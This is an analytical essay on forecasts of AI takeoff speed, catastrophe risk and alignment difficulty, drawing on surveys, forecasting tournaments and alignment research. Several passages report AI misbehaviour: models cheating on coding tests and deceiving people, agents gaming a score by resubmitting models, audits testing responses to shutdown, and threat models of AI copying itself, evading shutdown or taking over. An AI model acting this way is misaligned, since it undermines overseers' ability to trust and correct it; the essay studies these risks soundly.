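The intervals in the question may also have produced the stability. Someone with no firm view could read "two years" as "soon" and "thirty years" as "eventually", then give a low number for the first and a high one for the second. Respondents could keep doing this even as the news changed. Round numbers also make the medians more stable. If many people answer exactly 10%, the median can stay there even when many others change their minds.

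Müller and Bostrom used the same two intervals, and their results give some support to each explanation. The overall two-year median was 10%, the same as in ESPAI, even though the definitions and respondents differed. But the four groups they surveyed gave quite different answers.

| Group | Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
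| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| Highly cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

The groups gave different answers, so the intervals alone did not determine them. The conferences on artificial general intelligence attracted people committed to building it, who gave the highest figures and made up 42% of the sample. The overall 75% therefore partly reflects whom the researchers invited. Beliefs affect the answers, but the intervals could still shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

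ESPAI asked everyone about the same two intervals, but an experiment could separate the two explanations by varying them. It would randomly assign people to two groups and ask one about 2 and 10 years after HLMI and the other about 10 and 30 years, so that ten years is the longer interval for the first group and the shorter one for the second. People with settled views should give about the same ten-year answer in both groups. For explosive progress, that answer would be about 46% if the hazards in ESPAI's table are right. If people are only choosing a low number and a high one, the ten-year answer would be close to 80% in the first group and 20% in the second.

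### A pilot survey on faster AI progress

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters a more precise question. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would require progress to be three times as fast.

The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Comparing very different models this way is hard, so the question used a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models are equally capable.

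The median expert gave a 20% chance of such a speed-up and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The organisers also asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median then rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. Success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold speed-up would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

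The deadline makes the experts' lack of movement less surprising. The last two-year period that could count runs from January 2027 to the end of 2028. If AI matched human researchers only at the end of 2027, and progress until then had continued at its 2018–2023 pace, 2028 alone would need five years' worth of progress. A low answer could therefore reflect doubt that AI will speed up research, or only doubt that it will do so by the end of 2028. Measuring from the date AI matches the researchers, as ESPAI does with HLMI, would remove this ambiguity.

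METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it covers one company and compares recent progress with a different starting period.

The groups disagreed even more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year, the median expert gave a chance above 18% and the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up didn't close the gap. The written explanations help show why. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent drastic changes.

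With only 18 participants, changing a couple of answers could have moved these medians a lot. On some questions, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR saw signs that some had understood the terms differently. METR calls the results suggestive and wants to explore the disagreement before running a larger survey.

### What the AI Futures Model predicts

The AI Futures Model calculates takeoff speed from its inputs. Once AI can do all AI research, that speed depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the previous one. Better judgment in choosing experiments shortens the doublings, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lengthens them.

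AI Futures Project reports that, with Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17% each took less than 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 10 months when each takes 70% as long as the last, 30 months when all take the same time, and 78 months when each takes 20% longer. Growth in computing power would shorten the slower cases, but the forecast still depends greatly on a ratio that nobody has measured well.

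This version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and 43% within three years. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all mental tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Lifland raised the figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He told AXRP that his median was two years and his 80th percentile probably ten, "or maybe a bit more".

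Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a similar range in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He measures from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The table compares these forecasts with ESPAI's medians for vastly better AI.

| Forecaster | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
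| AI researchers, 2023 | – | 10% | – | – | – | 60% |
| Lifland, 2025–26 | 30% | 50% | 60% | – | 80% | – |
| Alexander | 25% | – | – | 50% | 75% | – |

The researchers' chance for ten years can't be higher than their 60% for thirty, so it is below both Lifland's 80% and Alexander's 75%, whatever their curve looks like between its two points. Lifland also starts counting earlier, since an Automated Coder may still be worse than people at many other tasks. However, ESPAI's question covers all professions, including physical ones, while Lifland's superintelligence only has to excel at mental tasks. Lifland and Alexander worked on the same scenario, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

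AI Futures Project changed its takeoff estimates again in 2026. Its model now accounts for the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also revised his estimate for research taste, but toward faster takeoff, after early results from a forthcoming evaluation suggested that AI was improving at it faster than he had thought. The group's forecasts leave out government intervention, while ESPAI's respondents could take into account intervention after HLMI, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

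### Why a model gives a full curve

A survey like ESPAI gives probabilities for only the two intervals it asks about, while a model can give the probability for any interval. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different input values, and each one produces a date for every milestone. Subtracting one milestone's date from another's within each simulation gives a takeoff time, and the share of simulations with a takeoff time under ten years is the probability of a takeoff in under ten years. Subtracting within each simulation also avoids the error of subtracting median dates.

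A model's full curve contains no more evidence than its inputs, so it can look more informative than it is. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own simpler model. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model's estimate of takeoff speed less than its date for the Automated Coder, because few people have studied what happens after AI automates research.

The forecasters also adjust the curve by hand. Brendan Halstead gave every simulation a maximum time between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This guarantees that expert-level AI arrives within ten years of the Automated Coder in about three-quarters of his simulations, and within five years in about half, regardless of the rest of the model. He added the limits because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips, but they make the long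 end of his forecast largely a judgement, much like a survey answer.

### Whether a later threshold means a faster takeoff

In the model, AI that is very good at speeding up research becomes a superhuman coder sooner and improves faster afterwards. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up more sharply than in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. Lifland adds that growth in computing power and staff will probably slow in the 2030s, which would make a late takeoff even slower.

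Kokotajlo isn't sure that a later threshold means a slower takeoff. If AI reaches the threshold late, companies will have built up far more computing power, and the first AI to get there may use that power inefficiently. That would leave a lot of room for quick improvement, so takeoff could be extremely fast.

ESPAI's results don't clearly favour either side. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the takeoff medians stayed the same. The only takeoff median that changed rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved by only a year. The two effects might cancel out, or respondents might not have connected the questions. Asking one random group to assume that HLMI arrives in 2030 and another to assume 2060 would show whether respondents think the date affects takeoff speed.

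How fast takeoff would be after a delay affects whether delaying AI is safe. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He worries that if the American–Chinese deal proposed in *AI 2040* collapsed, companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped, and takeoff would be faster than if they had never paused. He therefore proposes that, if the deal breaks down, the countries destroy any data centres built after it was made.

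## How the horizon affects estimates of alignment difficulty and catastrophe

Surveys rarely ask how hard it will be, by a given date, to align AI with its developers' intentions. They more often ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by then. A forecaster who gives a low probability may think that alignment is easy, that advanced AI is far away, or that people could stop an AI that misbehaves, so the answer is an imperfect substitute for an estimate of alignment difficulty.

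It helps to split the chance of catastrophe by a given date into three parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives by then) × P(alignment fails, given arrival) × P(great harm follows in time, given failure)

The risk of catastrophe by a given date depends on the chance that advanced AI arrives by then, the chance that alignment fails if it does, and the chance that a failure causes great harm. Only the second measures alignment difficulty, and a later date should mainly raise the first. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. For both dates, she puts the chance of failure at 20% and the chance of great harm after a failure at 25%. Her estimated risk of catastrophe is then 0.5% by 2030 and 3% by 2050, which is six times higher even though she thinks alignment is equally hard in both cases.

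The date can also affect the other two parts. Extra years may give researchers time to solve the problem, and a failure takes time to do damage. The split leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately cause with an obedient AI, though some of these surveys count them.

### A jump after 2030

In the 2022 XPT, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median estimates from 88 superforecasters were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Thirty AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so the estimates are old, but the pattern across dates is still useful.

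The table converts these medians into annual hazards, counting from the end of October 2022. It also includes the superforecasters' answers about two other causes of a catastrophe of the same size.

| Cause and group | To 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
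| Natural causes, superforecasters | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |

In the superforecasters' forecasts, the hazard from AI rises about 29-fold after 2030 and then falls by about a fifth. In the experts' forecasts, it rises five- to sixfold and then falls by about a third.

The last two rows are a rough control. Nuclear weapons already exist, and the forecast annual risk from them barely changes after 2030. The rate of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes should hardly change in a century. The superforecasters' estimates for natural disasters double, which may be a small effect of the horizon or just the difficulty of estimating tiny probabilities. Both changes are far smaller than 29-fold, so a distant date alone doesn't seem to make these forecasters raise the annual risk much.

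The figure of 29 is very sensitive to the median superforecaster's answer for 2030, though. If that answer had been 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the hazard would have risen less than threefold, and few people have a clear sense of the difference between those two probabilities.

The organisers also changed how they rewarded forecasts at this point. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, because outcomes as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time. This change could have produced the jump, but the scoring also changed for forecasts about nuclear war, which did not jump, so it probably explains little of the difference.

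Extinction follows a slightly different pattern. The superforecasters' medians for AI reducing the population below 5,000 were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, and the implied hazard keeps rising after 2050, to nearly five times its earlier level. That makes sense if killing almost everyone takes an AI much longer than killing a tenth of humanity. XPT teams that doubted extinction noted that millions of people live in very remote places.

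### How much arrival dates explain

The jump may simply reflect that most superforecasters didn't expect advanced AI before 2030. The XPT didn't ask directly when AGI would arrive, but it did ask whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for all three dates. Dividing each group's estimated risk of catastrophe by its estimated chance that AGI arrives gives a rough figure for how dangerous the group thought AGI would be.

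| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: chance of AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe divided by AGI | 1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| AI experts: chance of AGI | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| AI experts: catastrophe divided by AGI | 4% | 11% | 14% |

The superforecasters' estimate of cumulative risk is 73 times as high for 2050 as for 2030, and their estimate of the chance of AGI is about 20 times as high. The higher chance of AGI therefore explains most of the increase in risk, leaving a factor of about 3.6 unexplained.

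A delay between AGI's arrival and any catastrophe could explain the remaining gap between 2030 and 2050. If AGI arrives in late 2029, a catastrophe would have to follow almost at once to happen by 2030. If arrivals are spread evenly within each period and any catastrophe comes a fixed time after AGI, a delay of between six and seven years would close the gap, with about 5% of arrivals ending in catastrophe. A shorter delay would be enough if forecasters thought AGI was more likely near the end of the 2020s than at the start. So the superforecasters' jump doesn't show that they thought alignment would be harder in 2040 than in 2029.

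After 2050 the two groups' estimates move in opposite directions, as if superforecasters thought a late AGI slightly safer and experts thought it more dangerous. This is weak evidence, because only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, compared with 30 for the one about catastrophe.

The result of this division also depends heavily on how AGI is defined. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, 78 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. Their answers about Bostrom imply roughly 50% by the same year, if the hazard between 2050 and 2100 is constant. About 10% of AGI arrivals would end in catastrophe by 2070 using the first figure, and fewer than 3% using the second. The choice of definition alone can therefore put an estimate of alignment difficulty inferred from catastrophe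 forecasts off by a factor of four.

### Assuming AGI by 2070

Conditional forecasts deal with this problem by fixing the arrival date. The survey after the tournament asked people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
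| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row comes from the tournament answers of the people who took the later survey. Hadshar notes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure once they assumed AGI. However, the later question didn't state that AI had to cause the extinction. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was also 1%. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting nuclear war and engineered diseases rather than from assuming that AGI arrives.

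Comparing the estimates for 2100 and 2200 is more revealing, because arrival stays fixed and the horizon can affect the estimates only through the other two parts of the split. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk tripled, while the experts' hardly changed. If AGI arrives in 2050, the superforecasters' answers imply a hazard of about 0.02% a year both before and after 2100, while the experts' answers imply one that falls from about 0.12% a year to 0.01%.

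The experts' figures fit a test that humanity passes or fails within a few decades of building AGI, while the superforecasters' figures fit a permanent hazard, like living with nuclear weapons. The exact rates are uncertain because the survey paid nobody for accuracy and involved no discussion, but the difference between a twelvefold fall in the experts' rate and no fall in the superforecasters' is large.

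### From 2100 to the year 3023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such groups disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, discussing and forecasting. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

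The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and some of its members attributed their change to the public attention that followed GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question was about the next thousand years. This time it covered a broader set of harms, including AI halving the human population or making people's average rating of their lives fall below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because both the horizon and the definition had changed, these figures alone don't show that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will come. The participants also gave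 forecasts for the broader harms before 2100, which make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Broader harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Broader harms by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

When disagreement is measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from the broader definition, which cuts the gap from 167-fold to less than fivefold before the horizon changes. In percentage points, the broader definition slightly widens the gap, and all of the narrowing comes from the longer horizon. Both measures are valid. A sceptic who finds extinction almost unbelievable but can easily imagine AI making life miserable will change their estimate a lot when the definition broadens, whatever the horizon.

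The horizon itself matters because the groups expected the harm at different times. The concerned group gave the broader harms a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These add up to about 40% rather than 30% because the medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the median for the whole period.) The sceptics' estimate of the annual risk is about a third higher for the 22nd century than for the 21st, while the concerned group's falls by more than 90%.

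Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%, so expectations about AI's arrival can't explain their disagreement. They differed over how long such an AI would take to matter. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software and companies would adopt AI slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 and not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

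80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* sums up an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, by saying that sceptics tend to see change as gradual, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. The disagreement between extending trends and expecting breaks therefore also appears in estimates of catastrophe, where it is as much about society's response to AI as about AI itself.

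### One question about alignment with a date

In the same project, both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Dated questions about alignment like this one are rare.

Their near-term forecasts about alignment were therefore identical, but they drew different conclusions. If such a solution appeared, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. For the concerned group, almost all the danger comes from alignment being hard. The sceptics' low estimate doesn't depend on alignment being easy, so we can infer almost nothing from their catastrophe forecasts about how difficult they think it is. The question was flawed, however, because a panel chosen by the concerned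 group would decide whether the solution counted, and the sceptics may have doubted the panel more than the solution.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for any event before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. The best candidate was a finding by METR, or a similar organisation, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1% and said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant put the chance at 25% and said that no such finding by 2030 would lower their estimate only from 25% to about 23%. Learning whether the finding had occurred would remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of participants.

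### When a date makes no difference

In ESPAI, by contrast, the horizon seems not to matter. The 2023 survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
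| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5%. The mean fell by 1.8 percentage points, but the drop is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

The stable median may be sensible. In the same survey, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so a century leaves plenty of time for it to arrive and for any disaster to follow. Respondents who think like the XPT's experts would see little extra risk after the century. But people may also have ignored the deadline and given a number that to them meant "unlikely but serious". Five per cent is also a popular round answer, which helps keep the median stable.

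Answers to the third question support the more worrying interpretation. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. If naming a cause can double an estimate that it should lower, an unchanged median is weak evidence that respondents considered the deadline. A deadline of 20 years would be a better test than one of 100, because few respondents could believe that nearly all the risk falls within 20 years.

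The XPT results may exaggerate the effect of the horizon for the opposite reason. Each XPT forecaster gave answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the dates were hard to overlook, while each ESPAI respondent saw only one version of the question.

ESPAI also has two questions about specific years that relate more closely to alignment. The first was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. The median answer was "unlikely" (10–40%), and only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not. The second was whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was an even chance.

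Researchers gave a higher answer for 2043 than for 2028, which may mean they expect this part of alignment to become easier over those 15 years. The difference could also come from the wording, because the 2028 question is about typical systems, while one trustworthy system is enough for the 2043 question. Someone who expected no progress at all could therefore reasonably give a higher answer for 2043.

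Grace and colleagues asked directly how hard alignment is but gave no date, and 57% of respondents called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Respondents could have been thinking of today's models or of a superintelligence in 2060, so people who gave the same answer could still disagree about almost everything else.

### Reading the difficulty from current models

One way to forecast how difficult alignment will be is to measure how well it is going now and extrapolate. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He was nervous in early 2025, when heavier use of reinforcement learning was producing models that cheated on programming tests and deceived people, but by the end of the year he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

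Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI grades the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from that May. The fixes were simple, and some extra training data and reward signals reduced one type of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost zero. Leike admits that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but estimates that this explains only a small part of the improvement.

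He doesn't extend this trend all the way to superintelligence. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what models produce. He proposes building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, checking that it is trustworthy, and letting it work out how to align its successors. This plan replaces a forecast about a distant and very strange system with one about a system only slightly better than today's.

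*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the plan could work. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For up to two days, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

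The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to write a proposal. The agents' best method won on all seven failures the people had tackled, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

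Another experiment is closer to Leike's plan because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But the stronger model was only two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that lead equals less than two months of progress, so the result is encouraging about the next model but much less informative about one ten years away.

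Chen and colleagues note limits to their results. All ten failures already had good tests, but a failure that first appears in a more capable model would have none. Some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

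*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research is dangerous where people can't judge the work well enough to notice its errors. A reader of Leike's post adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake, with no one left to catch it.

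### Failures that appear only past a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is a mistake to extend the trend in current models to superintelligence. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*, they argue that basic features of the problem make superintelligence very hard to align. The central one is that people cannot learn from a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

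The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a constant 5% chance that developers miss a serious flaw. While AI is weak, they discover the flaw later, fix it and learn from it. Once AI is strong enough to prevent them from fixing it, each generation carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, which compounds to 23% over five generations. Alignment is no harder than before, so in terms of the three-part split, the break is in the chance that failure leads to harm.

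Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment becomes harder as well, because methods that worked on AI people could correct would have to keep working on AI they couldn't. According to a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, before AI crosses that threshold "you can observe your failures and learn from them", and even if the transition is smooth, the methods still have to work afterward. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to space probes, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can't reach after launch.

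A result from Chen and colleagues partly supports this view. When the agents improved a model's score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Using three to five varied tests fixed this, but the researchers could vary the tests because they already knew what kind of failure to look for. Leike, too, accepts that many current methods won't work the same way once people can no longer follow what a model is doing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also rates most current models as pretty well aligned without treating the problem as solved.

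Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that a warning is useful only to someone who knows what to do about it. They think AI companies have already had warnings and haven't reacted in any meaningful way. Leike's account of 2025 is a fairly good counterexample, since Anthropic saw its models misbehaving and largely fixed the behaviours it could measure. The two sides disagree about whether it fixed the cause or only the visible signs.

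The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to the threshold itself. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he complains that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the crews that returned safely. He also argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single point of no return. The first objection is strong, because engineers have sometimes succeeded at things they couldn't fully rehearse. The second is weaker, because experience so far wouldn't show a threshold that nobody has reached.

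Other critics accept that there will be a first critical try and ask how much people can learn before it. As a commenter on *Irretrievability* describes their position, researchers can study kinds of misalignment that appear early, and can use the earlier, still trustworthy AI to prepare for kinds that appear late. How well either approach would work is a matter of degree and depends partly on takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff leaves little time between the last harmless failure and the first fatal one.

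Evidence from the next few years may do little to show which of the two views is right. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely, and that models have a 90% chance of behaving well until 2030 if the first view is right and an 80% chance if the second, which places the threshold later, is right. Seeing well-behaved models in 2030 would raise this person's confidence in the first view only from 50% to 53%. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had similar difficulty finding events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100.

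A bad result would be more informative. If simple fixes stopped working on new models, or if the agents' methods failed as the gap between the weaker and the stronger model grew, the trend that optimists rely on would become evidence against their view. Researchers could test the second possibility now by repeating the Sonnet 5 experiment with larger gaps.

Forecasts of alignment failure also depend on what people do, which is much harder to predict for 2040 than for next year. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He believes international coordination and heavy spending on safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves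 open, along with how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Two people who agree about the technical problem could therefore give very different chances of catastrophe by 2040 if only one of them expects governments and companies to make a serious effort.
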